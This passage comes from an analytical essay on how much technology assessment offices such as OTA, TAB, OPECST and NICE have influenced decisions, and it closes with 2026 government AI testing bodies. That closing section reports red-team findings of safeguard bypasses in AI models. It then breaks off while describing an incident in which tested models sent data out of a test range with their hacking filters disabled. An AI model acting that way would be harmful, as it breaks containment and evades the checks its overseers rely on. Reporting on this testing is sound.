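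- A study of a long power blackout led to a review of civil protection and to measures to improve it.
- Christian Democrats passed a study of summer time to the European Parliament, which voted in 2019 to end the clock changes. The vote depended on member states agreeing on a timetable, so it did not stop the changes by itself.

The first two could well reach level 2, and the blackout study might reach level 3 if it changed equipment or emergency plans. Grunwald offers all three as examples, so three out of 200 is not a success rate. But the head of the office, the directors surveyed in 2003 and the thesis on Congress all indicate that most assessments inform somebody and few directly influence a decision. The evidence is too poor to estimate a percentage.

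### Why use in debate is not steering

Members of parliament can quote a report without it changing their decisions. In a debate on a new pesticide, one member might quote an assessment's figures on crop yields and another its figures on bees. The office can then count two citations, but if the governing parties had already agreed to approve the pesticide, the report would not have changed the vote. A balanced report is especially easy to use this way because it contains material that each side can quote.

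Citations also depend on how briefings are distributed. British parliamentary staff often put POST's briefings into the packs that members receive before a debate, so members naturally quote them. One briefing, on rare earth metals, informed a House of Commons committee's inquiry into strategically important minerals. To count it as steering, someone would have to show that the committee took a recommendation from it, that the government accepted the recommendation, and that a mine or factory operated differently as a result.

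### The French citizens' conference, 1998

In 1998, OPECST used the Danish consensus conference model for a dispute in France about genetically modified crops. Policy hardly changed afterwards, although the 1991 nuclear waste law had closely followed OPECST's advice.

The dispute was about Bt176, a maize that resists insects and a herbicide. In February 1997 the French government allowed companies to sell it but banned farmers from growing it, and critics on every side called this incoherent. A new government took office after elections that spring. In November it authorised cultivation and announced a public debate, in the form of a citizens' conference, in the same press release. It also promised labelling, monitoring of the maize and a more open expert committee, and it held back other modified plants until the debate was over. Marris and Joly (1999) report in *Between Consensus and Citizens*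 that environmental groups accused the government of deciding first and consulting afterwards.

In June 1998 the panel questioned 27 experts, then spent 20 hours writing its report overnight. Observers summed up the report as "yes but". The panel accepted modified crops on conditions including reliable labelling and more public research on ecological risks. Some members wanted a moratorium until the government had met those conditions.

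The government announced its policy on 30 July. It authorised two more kinds of maize, suspended approvals for two years for plants such as oilseed rape that can cross with other species, and repeated its promises on labelling. Marris and Joly judge this to be essentially the same policy as that of November 1997.

Since the policy came first, its agreement with the panel does not show that the panel influenced it. The cases where the panel wanted something else are a better test. The panel asked for a ban on antibiotic resistance genes in modified plants, but the government decided to consider them case by case. It asked for a law on liability for future harm, and the July decisions did not include one. It also wanted representatives of society to take part in regulation, but by the end of 1999 there had been no major reform. The government never explicitly replied to the panel's report.

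Marris and Joly still think the conference mattered. Senior officials told them that the panel had backed up the government's position, which not everyone in government had accepted before. Public money later went into research on the wider effects of modified crops, such as changes in farming practice. In June 1999 France also helped bring about a halt to new approvals in the European Union. All this was broadly in line with the panel's wishes, but Marris and Joly themselves say the foundations were there before the panel met.

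The conference's one practical effect came from its timing. It gave the government a respectable reason to postpone difficult decisions for several months, and during that delay some modified varieties that the European Commission had already accepted could not enter the European market. But any other inquiry could have given the government the same delay. The panel's advice reaches outcome level 1.

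### American semiconductors and a bioweapons detector

After OTA closed, Congress gradually moved technology assessment to the General Accounting Office, which became the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2004. GAO started with a small programme in 2002 and opened a science and technology office in 2019. That office soon had about 150 staff, roughly as many as OTA had.

The chip shortage of the early 2020s looked like a good opportunity for technology assessment at the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Congress was writing the CHIPS and Science Act, a $280 billion package intended partly to bring semiconductor factories back to the United States. GAO's specialists briefed committees, compiled more than 70 policy options and later published a 39-page report. The Act became law in August 2022.

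Washington Monthly's article first presents this as a victory for GAO because the Act reflected many of its recommendations. But GAO drew its options from other published sources and expert interviews, and it listed more than 70, so almost any semiconductor law would have matched several. The article later acknowledges that GAO's work came late in the drafting and lacked detail on how to turn ideas into policy. John Neumann, the office's director, told the magazine that its influence on the Act was likely limited. His answer is believable because he had an interest in claiming more. The case therefore reaches level 1 at most.

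GAO seems to have had more effect when it asked a narrower question. The Department of Homeland Security runs BioWatch, a network that samples the air in dozens of cities for signs of a biological attack. The department wanted to replace BioWatch with BD-21, a system that would use machine learning to interpret sensor data. In 2021 GAO's specialists found that the underlying technologies had inherent limits that could cause more false alarms. The department agreed and withdrew the programme, at least for the time being.

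If the review caused the withdrawal, it reaches level 3, because the government stopped developing something. The department's agreement makes a causal link plausible, but this is one magazine's account, and the department has not said whether it will revive the project. The review was also closer to an audit than to most technology assessments, because GAO checked whether a particular device would work for the agency paying for it and did not have to predict its effects on society.

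### The Sänger spaceplane

One of TAB's first studies, on the Sänger project, is a better candidate for an exception. Sänger was a German design for a reusable two-stage spacecraft. The lower stage would take off from a runway like an aircraft and fly at several times the speed of sound, and a rocket-powered glider would then separate from it and continue into orbit. The research ministry had been funding work on the lower stage since 1988. In May 1990 the Bundestag's research committee asked TAB to assess the project.

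TAB's *Technikfolgen-Abschätzung zum Raumtransportsystem »SÄNGER«* describes Sänger as cheap to fly but very expensive to develop. A launch would cost 23 million accounting units, the currency of European space budgets, against 277 million for Hermes, a planned European space glider. Development would take at least 20 years and cost about 23 billion units. Spread over 12 launches a year for 20 years, the development cost would add about 96 million units to each launch, ignoring interest, and make it five times as expensive. TAB estimated demand at only 12 to 14 launches a year, probably too few to realise the savings. Sänger would also be louder than Concorde and would probably need an airport in an almost uninhabited area.

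TAB finished its assessment in June 1992 and gave the committee three options. The ministry could stop funding projects until Germany had settled its space policy, continue as before, or broaden the research to technologies useful for several kinds of spacecraft and do less work specific to Sänger.

The committee unanimously chose the third option on 13 January 1993. According to its *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Forschung, Technologie und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1993), stopping would waste work in progress and lose expertise, while continuing unchanged would mean assuming that Europe would choose Sänger, which nobody could know. The committee closely followed the wording of TAB's option and attached the study to its report.

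This written evidence is much better than that in most of the other cases. But the committee kept the DM 145 million that the ministry had planned for 1993 to 1995, about DM 48 million a year. The ministry had spent DM 194 million up to the end of 1992, about DM 39 million a year, so spending was due to rise.

The programme ended in 1995, and nobody built the spaceplane. TAB probably didn't cause this, since the committee had wanted to extend the research and the extension ran out. There were other reasons not to go further. The federal budget was under strain, and the next phase depended on foreign partners. The ministry had also counted on technology from Hermes for Sänger's upper stage, but Europe gave up Hermes in the early 1990s. TAB's advice to settle Germany's aims in space before starting the next phase may have made it easier to stop, but Sänger would have looked expensive without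 it.

The study reaches level 2 because the committee redesigned the research programme. It would reach level 3 if project records showed that the ministry moved money from Sänger to other designs between 1993 and 1995.

### Is informing debate enough?

The TAMI members thought it too narrow to judge assessments by changed decisions, and Grunwald's view of technology assessment supports them. He argues that scientists have a mandate to supply knowledge, and politicians to judge it and act. He borrows a comparison with map-making, in which advisers draw the possible routes and politicians choose one. On this view, a good report has served its purpose even if parliament reads it and then votes as it had always intended, and an office that tried to push politicians towards a result would be taking over a decision that voters had given to them.

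Graves makes a similar case for OTA, which he thinks was valuable because it informed Congress early without taking sides. Informal conversations between its experts and congressional staff, which leave almost no record, were in his view at least as important as the reports.

Assessments can also be slow to change how people think. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez suggest that opinions may have to change before laws do, and that an office's effect on policy shows only over several years. In France, the months of debate around the citizens' conference pushed food retailers and a national research institute to set out their positions on modified crops, and new campaign groups appeared. These developments may have affected the dispute for longer than the panel's recommendations did, though the panel had recommended none of them.

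This strengthens the case for funding the offices just to inform. It also makes a long list of level 0 and level 1 cases less embarrassing, since many of those studies did what the parliament asked.

The argument that assessment offices inform politicians and influence them slowly does little to show that the offices steer technology. If their job is to inform and leave the choice to others, any change to a technology is a by-product and should be rare. The slow effects are probably real, but every journalist, lobbyist and scientist who spoke to the same politicians over the same years could claim the same influence. Slow influence would not necessarily lead to more caution either, since a careful report can calm opponents and help a technology along.

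A parliament could measure some of this by giving a briefing to a random half of its members before anyone else had seen it, then comparing the questions the two halves asked and the amendments they proposed over the following year. Members talk to each other, which would blur the comparison, but the result would still be better evidence than download figures.

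## Institutional features that went with influence and with survival

The table below compares the cases, strongest first. It adds one more weak case, a Danish panel of 14 citizens that discussed genetically modified food in March 1999. The panel wanted strict regulation but no ban, and more public research so that the authorities would know as much as the manufacturers. Gakhal and Chen (2020), in *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods*, found no information on whether any of these recommendations became policy.

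"Public control" in the table means that public money paid for the technology or that a law governed its use.

| Case | Outcome level | Who asked for the study | Decision point near? | Public control | Access to information | Form of advice | Binding power | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines in England (NICE) | 3 | Ministers | Yes, every appraisal | Money | Companies submit evidence | Recommendation | Yes | Legal deadline for funding |
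| French nuclear waste | 3 for research, 2 for disposal | Prime minister | Yes | Money and law | Agencies testified | Recommendations | No, but the rapporteur also handled the bill | Repeated reports |
| American lie detectors | 3 | House committee | For federal tests; the private ban came five years later | Law | Published studies only | Finding on validity | No | 1990 study of written tests |
| BD-21 bioweapons detector | 3, if the review caused the withdrawal | Not known | Yes | Money | Not known | Technical finding | No | None known |
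| American energy research | 2 | Two congressional chairmen | Yes, yearly revision | Money | Agency plans and budgets | Criticism of the plan | No | Second report within a year |
| American hazardous waste | 2 | Congressional committees | Yes | Money and law | Agency decisions and site records | Options and a proposed strategy | No | Reports in 1988 and 1989 |
| Sänger spaceplane | 2 | Bundestag committee | Yes | Money | Project plans and costs | Three options | No | None known |
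| Missile defence | 1 | OTA, later Congress | Yes, yearly budget | Money | Secret briefings; Pentagon limited publication | Verdict, then broader analysis | No | Two further studies |
| Danish gene technology panel | 1 | Danish Board | Yes, perhaps too near | Money | Experts questioned | Panel statement | No | 1992 panel on animals |
| Danish irradiation panel | 1 | Danish Board, with a parliamentary committee | Yes | Law | Experts questioned | Panel statement | No | None known |
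| French citizens' conference | 1 | Government | Main decision already taken | Law | Experts questioned | Panel recommendations | No | No official reply |
| American semiconductors | 1 at most | Not known | Yes, but the advice came late | Money | Published sources and interviews | Over 70 options | No | Later report |
| Danish modified food panel | 0 on present evidence | Danish Board | None known | Law | Experts questioned | Panel recommendations | No | None known |

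### What separates the strong cases from the weak ones

NICE is the only body in the table whose advice is binding, and its effect is also the easiest to trace. The French rapporteurs came closest to having that power, because they could vote on their own recommendations, while all the other bodies had to persuade someone else to act on theirs.

Having politicians as members does not guarantee influence. In 2008 the parliament of Catalonia set up an advisory board with ten of its own members and ten people from scientific institutions, a structure that formally resembles OPECST. But the board had no staff or budget of its own, and the scientific institutions paid for the studies. Böhle and Moniz report in *No Countries for Old Technology Assessment?* that the board completed less than one study a year on average and had rather limited impact.

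All the cases had public control, so it does not distinguish the strong ones from the weak. A decision was near in all the strong cases but also in most of the weak ones, so good timing is probably necessary but not sufficient. Requests followed a similar pattern. In the strong cases where the requester is known, it was a politician with some part in the decision. But the French government also requested the citizens' conference, after it had authorised the maize.

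NICE and OPECST influenced decisions by making recommendations, but the citizens' panels also made recommendations and achieved little. TAB's study of Sänger offered three options and was influential, while GAO's work on semiconductors offered over 70 and had hardly any influence. The influential studies more often contained something specific enough to use directly in a decision, such as the distinction between screening job applicants and investigating a theft.

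Assessment offices usually depended on somebody else's power to get information. OTA's board could issue subpoenas but never did. Peter Blair, the former assistant director, told Statecraft that when an agency was reluctant to hand over technical data, OTA asked its board members for help. By the late 1980s many of them chaired the committees that oversaw those agencies, so OTA usually got the data. Their help was not enough on missile defence, where the Pentagon kept three chapters of OTA's report from the public. Companies give NICE their evidence because they want the health service to buy their medicines.

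OTA and OPECST used follow-up studies to check what agencies had done about energy and waste, but OTA also returned to missile defence twice without changing the budget. Allies may have mattered more than any feature in the table. In most of the strong cases, someone powerful already wanted a similar change, as the unions and the House did with lie detectors. OTA's missile defence studies, by contrast, went against the president's programme.

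These patterns are weak evidence. The 13 cases come from only six institutions, and four of the cases are OTA's. Most are in the table because somebody thought them important enough to document, and the entries are judgements made with the outcomes already known. Chance alone could also produce a pattern in a table this small. If a coin toss decided yes or no for each of the seven features, there would be about an even chance that at least one feature matched the division into strong and weak cases, or its reverse, in ten or more of the 13.

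### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) examined scientific advice outside technology assessment, on groundwater, El Niño forecasts, farming and fisheries. They concluded that advice influences decisions only if the people receiving it find it salient, credible and legitimate.

- Salient advice is relevant to a choice the recipient faces and arrives at the right time.
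- Credible advice meets the recipient's standards of scientific plausibility and technical quality.
- Legitimate advice comes from a process that the recipient considers unbiased and fair to the different interests involved.

Each audience makes these judgements for itself, so a report can satisfy one and fail with another. People who cannot check the science often judge credibility by who took part and which organisation produced the work.

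Advice has to reach a minimum level of relevance, credibility and legitimacy. The Global Biodiversity Assessment had little effect on the countries it was meant for because it answered questions that did not interest them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, took great care to be credible in its early years, but participants from developing countries still objected that it included too few of their scientists and too little of their perspective.

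Improving one quality of an assessment can damage another. If politicians help choose the questions, the answers will be more useful to them, but other people may suspect that politics influenced the science. Keeping politicians out protects the science, but the experts may then study a question no one has to decide. Bringing in more groups can make the process fairer, but it can also change the subject so much that the original audience loses interest.

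Sometimes all three improve together. In south-western Nebraska, farmers and water managers wanted to know how quickly their aquifer would shrink if the authorities limited pumping or farmers grew wheat instead of corn. Federal and university scientists built a model to find out, using local measurements and outside review. Two local officials passed questions and results between the groups. The farmers' involvement made the model more relevant and the process fairer, and the local data made the results more believable.

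Cash and colleagues do not say how much of each quality is enough, which weakens the theory. Whenever a parliament ignores a report, someone can find afterwards that one of the three was missing. The theory is more useful for following changes within a single office, such as OTA, which changed considerably.

In the 1970s several members of OTA's board placed their own aides in the office. That probably kept its work close to those members' interests, but it made others doubt its independence. Daddario resigned as director in May 1977, and a week later a Republican left the board, complaining that Senator Kennedy had turned it into a "one-man operation". Kennedy denied trying to take over OTA, and Daddario denied that anyone had forced him out.

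Russell Peterson, the next director, ended the practice of placing aides. According to The New Atlantis, one senator threatened to halve OTA's budget in response, and Peterson answered that he would rather have half the budget and a credible organisation. Under Gibbons, OTA also required a committee's senior minority member to agree to the chair's request for a study. These rules made the process fairer, but some members found the results less useful. One leading congressman complained that Congress needed "clear strategic advice" instead of a list of options.

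Carter's paper on missile defence gave a clear answer, but the process behind it was easy to attack. The 1985 study had a fairer process and gave a more cautious answer.

OTA sometimes avoided the trade-off. When Congress debated clean air legislation in the late 1980s, OTA's work was directly relevant to the bill, and both parties could use it. After publishing an assessment, its staff worked out for both sides of a committee how a particular clause would affect a particular state. Blair remembers this as one of OTA's most influential periods, though his memory doesn't prove that the estimates changed the law.

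### Neutrality as a way to survive

*The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, by the political scientist Bruce Bimber, explains OTA's neutrality by the institution it served. Experts who advise a president serve one person and can gain influence by helping him win arguments. OTA served both parties in both chambers, and all of their members could affect its budget. If it took one side, it made enemies on the other. Listing options without choosing between them was therefore a survival strategy as well as a professional ideal.

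This reverses the common view that contact with politics makes experts partisan. In Bimber's account, political pressure from many directions pushed OTA towards neutrality.

OTA's early history supports him. The office was in most danger in the 1970s, when it seemed to belong to Kennedy, and it became more secure after Peterson and Gibbons put some distance between the board and the staff. Its inflation-adjusted funding peaked in 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service.

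But neutrality also made OTA easy to overlook. Kunkle, writing as Congress considered closing OTA, warned that an office that avoids controversy "risks becoming invisible". If OTA became more assertive, the new Republican majority would probably shut it down. If it promised only to supply quick information, members could reasonably ask why they needed it when they already had the Congressional Research Service. Kunkle's claim that OTA largely avoided contentious subjects after 1984 goes too far, since OTA published two more studies of missile defence after that.

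### How Congress closed OTA

OTA was in trouble before the Republicans took control of Congress. Roger Herdman, who succeeded Gibbons in 1993, learned from board members during the selection process that money would be tighter and that reports had to come out faster. He cut the number of managers and reorganised the programmes. A handful of conservatives tried and failed to end OTA's funding that year.

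In November 1994 the Republicans won both chambers of Congress for the first time in four decades. Their House candidates had campaigned on the Contract with America, which promised cuts to congressional spending, among other things. Senator Connie Mack of Florida became chairman of the subcommittee that handled Congress's own budget. *On the Edge* (1995), from AIP's science policy news service FYI, reports that by March 1995 he had announced his intention to end OTA's funding. *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995), also from FYI, says that Senate leaders wanted to cut $200 million from a congressional budget of $2.4 billion. OTA cost about $22 million, so closing it would provide about 11 percent of the saving.

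In the House, the Appropriations Committee also proposed closing OTA. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill, praised its "invaluable service" but said that other agencies did the same work. Amo Houghton, a Republican who supported OTA, proposed moving it into the Library of Congress with a budget of about $15 million and 50 fewer jobs. The House narrowly agreed, which surprised Herdman, according to Sternberg in *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress*.

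The Senate Appropriations Committee rejected this plan, arguing that OTA and the Congressional Research Service worked so differently that a merger would harm the Research Service. In the end Congress provided only $3.6 million to close the office. Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, found the staff still hard at work in the last days of September, just before OTA shut. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, and in 2026 some members were working on a bill to bring it back.

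### Why Congress chose OTA

Bimber (1998), in *The Death of an Agency*, called the closure "budget symbolism". The new majority wanted to look serious about spending, but powerful interests protected most agencies. OTA was small and little known, and had no group of voters behind it. Blair (2013), in *Closing OTA*, also emphasised that OTA was by far the smallest of Congress's agencies. The General Accounting Office lost 39 percent of its staff between 1992 and 1998, many more jobs than OTA ever had, but only OTA's closure let politicians say they had abolished a whole agency.

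Symbolism explains why OTA was a tempting target better than it explains why so few members defended it. Blair argues that it had few defenders because it worked mainly for committee leaders. About a third of the members of the new Congress were newcomers, and most had never heard of OTA. House Republicans had been in the minority for forty years, so even long-serving ones had needed a Democratic chair to pass on their requests. This explanation is convincing, but it does not account for why the House, which had a very large group of new members, voted to keep a smaller OTA while the Senate insisted on closing it.

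OTA's slowness was a problem. Robert Walker, who became chairman of the House Science Committee in 1995, said that OTA had no feel for the "legislative rhythm" and that its reports often came after Congress had made the decision. Julie Gorte, a former OTA staff member, replied that OTA dealt with slow-building problems, the "termites in the basement", and left urgent ones to others. Many of its subjects did return to Congress year after year. But slow reports cannot fully explain the closure, because the National Academies, private bodies that also advise the government, regularly took longer and still received requests from Congress. The difference is that Congress had to fund OTA, but not the Academies, from its own budget.

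The role of missile defence in OTA's closure is harder to judge, because few politicians would admit to closing an office out of revenge. Some Republicans were angry about OTA's work on the subject. General Daniel Graham, who supported missile defence, resigned from an OTA advisory committee and accused Gibbons of leaking to the press to advance his "personal point of view". In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called the work "pernicious and distorted". The New Atlantis reports that many Republicans were still bitter in 1995.

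Blair does not think missile defence was the main reason for OTA's closure, and the budget records support him. Republicans controlled the Senate when Carter's paper appeared in 1984, yet Congress raised OTA's staff limit from 139 to 143 for the following budget year. Seven years passed between the last missile defence study and the closure. The old quarrel probably made some Republicans less willing to save OTA, but it does not explain the timing of the closure.

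Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House in 1995, complained more broadly that OTA was a bureaucracy, staffed largely by liberal Democrats, that often gave Congress bad advice. Some of this was fair. Former employees told The New Atlantis that 80 to 90 percent of their colleagues were Democrats, and Gibbons had left in 1993 to become President Bill Clinton's science adviser, taking several senior staff with him. This gave Republicans a reason to doubt that the process was fair, though it does not prove that the reports were biased.

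Gingrich also argued that members could ask scientists themselves, and some did. Senator Orrin Hatch consulted a paediatrician and a cancer researcher he knew before deciding in 2001 to support embryonic stem cell research. But what a member learns this way depends on whom he happens to know, and he may be unable to tell which of two disagreeing experts is right. "What you really need, Congressman, is a house inspector," Blair told a sceptical member at a hearing in 2005, comparing the problem to buying a house.

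Erica Goldman, who works on science policy, blames a lack of demand. In *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), she uses the theory of Cash and colleagues to argue that OTA earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience, because too few members used it. She is right about most members, but committee chairs kept requesting studies, and the Senate committee that wrote the polygraph bill quoted OTA's conclusion, so OTA's work was salient to the people who asked for it. Goldman also overstates OTA's legitimacy. Helms made his attack in 1988, even though a news agency headline was calling OTA a "nonpartisan player" by that year.

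OTA therefore had all three qualities for one group of politicians and lost its funding when another group took over. The wish for a symbolic cut and the lack of ordinary users explain the closure best. According to The New Atlantis, Congress had saved several hundred million dollars on new computers for the Social Security Administration by using options from a 1994 OTA report. If that is right, one study saved many times OTA's annual budget, but the savings did not give most members a reason to defend the office.

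### How the Danish Board lost its public status

The Danish Board of Technology had no comparable fight with either side of politics. On 15 November 2011 the government and five other parties agreed how to divide Denmark's research reserve for 2012, and their agreement ended the Board's grant. The governing coalition included the Socialist People's Party, which in 1986 had wanted the Board to control more money.

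Three days later, officials from ten other European assessment bodies protested to the Danish parliament. In their open letter, EPTA (2011), they praised the Board as a world leader in public participation and pointed out that it was leading a €5.4 million European project to help other countries set up assessment offices.

The parties did not change their minds. The research minister introduced a bill to repeal the Board's law on 1 February, in a written statement to parliament, *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (Østergaard, 2012). He said the parties also wanted to open up the field in which the Board had worked. A parliamentary committee later asked him to respond to a letter from the Board. In his reply, *Svar på L 79* (Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser, 2012), he wrote that every party in parliament had backed the agreement because research needed the money, and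 that this need had forced them to set very strict priorities. The final law, Folketinget's *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet*, transferred all the Board's assets and debts to the ministry.

The Board's work continued in a private non-profit foundation, established on 20 June 2012. The foundation expected an income of about 9 million kroner that year, which it had to earn from clients such as local authorities and the European Commission. It also expected a parliamentary committee to choose two members of its board of representatives, which would keep some connection to parliament.

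In its entry for EPTA, the foundation says that members of parliament greatly appreciated the Board's work. It attributes the closure partly to the growing division of Danish politics into a left and a right bloc. Parties that seldom worked across this division had less use for independent advice, and over five years parliament had asked for far fewer hearings. The foundation has an interest in blaming politics rather than the Board's own work, but the fall in requests is a specific sign of weak demand. It is also compatible with the minister's explanation, since parties under pressure to find money are likely to take it from something they seldom use.

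The Danish case also suggests that an office can close without partisan anger. Parties from both blocs together ended the Board's grant, despite its international reputation.

### Does neutrality limit an office's influence?

*The Political Economy of Expertise*, an essay in the online magazine Cato Unbound, argues that neutrality left OTA with few enemies but nobody to defend it. It suggests that a less neutral office might have survived with one party's support. That seems unlikely, because an OTA allied with the Democrats would have been an even easier target in 1995, and one allied with the Republicans would first have had to survive decades of Democratic control of the House.

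Congress closed OTA in 1995 but kept other neutral agencies. The Congressional Research Service answers about half a million questions a year, so almost every office in Congress would notice if it disappeared. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills will cost, and the rules of Congress call for its estimates before most bills reach a vote. Bimber observed that OTA had a less formal role in making policy than the other agencies did. OTA was vulnerable because Congress could do its daily work without it.

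Neutrality limited what OTA could achieve on some questions more than on others. OTA could not tell Congress whether honest job applicants mattered more than losses from theft, but it could say that no good evidence supported screening applicants with a lie detector, and that finding helped shape a law. An office can stay neutral about goals and still be blunt about facts, though this is risky when the facts count against something a powerful politician has promised, as they did with missile defence.

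OPECST and NICE gave up more neutrality and gained more influence, but this created problems for both. OPECST ended up judging a programme that was partly its own, and NICE lost control of its cost limit. NICE's decisions commit public money, so companies and foreign governments have good reason to press for changes to its rules. OTA never had enough power to attract such pressure.

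## What today's AI assessment bodies have changed

Most of the public bodies that assess frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, cannot compel anyone to act, whereas NICE can make the English health service pay for a medicine. A few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the strongest models and usually decide for themselves whether a government may examine one before customers get it.

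In pre-deployment testing, an outside body examines a model before its public release. Testers might measure how well the model can break into a computer network, or look for ways around the safeguards that stop it from helping someone build a weapon. Companies often summarise the results in a system card, a document they publish with a new model.

### Bodies that test and bodies that review research

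Three of the five bodies below can test models themselves, while the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel bring together existing research.

| Body | Resources | Access to unreleased models | Power to delay or forbid a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), United States | About $15 million in 2026 | Voluntary | None |
| AI Security Institute (AISI), United Kingdom | Almost six times CAISI's funding and over three times its staff | Voluntary | None |
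| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Powers mainly cover models already on the market | Can restrict or withdraw a model |
| International AI Safety Report | Outside experts | None | None |
| UN scientific panel | 40 members | None | None |

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. A third of its money this year is a loan from another government fund, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. OTA had a bigger budget in 1995 than CAISI has now, even before adjusting for inflation. NIST (2026) said in May that developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that it can test their dangerous abilities thoroughly. But no law requires a company to supply a model or act on the results.

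AISI, founded in November 2023, is part of the British science department. Transformer's comparison implies a budget of just under $90 million. By the end of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models. Like CAISI, it has no regulatory powers, but it is better connected. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre.

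The EU AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's 2024 AI Act. The Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model, fine its developer and, if necessary, restrict the model or take it off the European market. These powers were due to start on 2 August 2026. On paper, the Office therefore comes closest to having NICE's authority, but none of the fixes and delays described below came from it. After the testing incidents of summer 2026, European regulators were in talks with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the website of the radio station WDEZ.

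The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and AISI coordinated its interim edition in 2024. The November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes how developers combine several safeguards so that the failure of one matters less. Companies were already doing this, so the description isn't evidence that the report influenced them. The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel in August 2025 to summarise research every year without prescribing policies. The report and the panel may help governments discuss AI, which would be level 1, but no documented change to a model traces back to either.

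### Weaknesses that companies fixed

The best evidence that these bodies have had influence is that AI companies report fixing security faults they found. In September 2025 AISI published a post about its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI to make their models more secure, and both companies gave their own accounts. OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out web tasks for users. An attacker might have used them to take over a session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It also credited AISI with more than a dozen reports about ways around its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic wrote that one discovery by government testers had led it to restructure a safeguard instead of fixing a single flaw.

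These cases reach level 3 in a narrow sense, because outside testers reported a fault and the company changed its product. The accounts of the fixes come from the companies, which have an interest in looking cooperative, but they are specific. Somebody else might have found the same faults later, since companies also hire private testers and reward people who report weaknesses, but there is still some value in finding a fault before an attacker does.

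AISI has apparently contributed more than CAISI since then. According to Transformer, the 2026 system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. A listing shows that the company received the finding, but not that it fixed the problem.

Computer Weekly reported AISI's broader conclusion that testers could get around the safeguards of every system they had examined, but that the safeguards were improving. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that AISI worked with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before wide use, but he was defending his own government's programme. Companies also had other reasons to improve their safeguards, such as pressure from business customers and their own security research. The general improvement is therefore much weaker evidence of AISI's influence than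 the individual fixes.

### Two restricted releases in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government twice limited who could use a new model. These restrictions affected far more people than a security fix, but neither seems to have started with a test by CAISI.

On 12 June the Commerce Department's export control office ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the order but took the models offline, according to Fortune (2026). The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the department apparently acted on another company's warning that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws.

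CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, and its head at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But in Transformer's view, the decision resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers and business leaders, and the tests had little influence on it. The order changed who could use a technology, which is a level 3 effect, but CAISI deserves little or no credit for it.

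In the second intervention, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios, which relied on one unnamed source, called this the first such request before a release. OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it was starting with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. It also said that it did not like releasing models this way.

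On 8 July Axios' *Scoop* (2026), again citing an unnamed source, reported that OpenAI could release GPT-5.6 widely after additional testing by CAISI. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. By then the restriction had lasted about twelve days.

CAISI's part is easier to see here than in the Anthropic case. But the White House asked for the limit before the additional tests took place, so the tests cannot have caused it. They may have shortened the delay by reassuring officials, or lengthened it because officials waited for the results. Transformer describes CAISI's role in both the delay and the approval as peripheral. The case reaches level 3 for the government, and its testers appear to have contributed less, though this is uncertain.

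### A testing process that few people can see

President Donald Trump had already signed an order on 2 June that set up a new testing process and gave the most important decision in it to another agency. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order explicitly does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval before release.

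Officials finalised the tests by 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had entered other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The June order had set a 60-day deadline that ran out on 1 August, so officials were probably keeping to that schedule rather than responding to the disclosures.

The White House had still not published the framework more than a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The benchmarks themselves are classified. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the threshold and decide which models exceed it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes.

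CAISI's work has also become harder to follow. Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the June order, according to anonymous sources in a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd (2026) took the press reports seriously enough to write to the White House about them. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department why the White House had reportedly removed two of CAISI's leaders. CAISI had no permanent director at the time.

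The pause was evidently incomplete, because in late July AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. CAISI may have influenced releases in ways that nobody outside the government and the companies can check.

### When tests reached real systems

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI researchers were comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into, and had run seven models a total of 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that they had deliberately given the models internet access to let them download tools as a human attacker would. They had also switched off the AI companies' filters against hacking.

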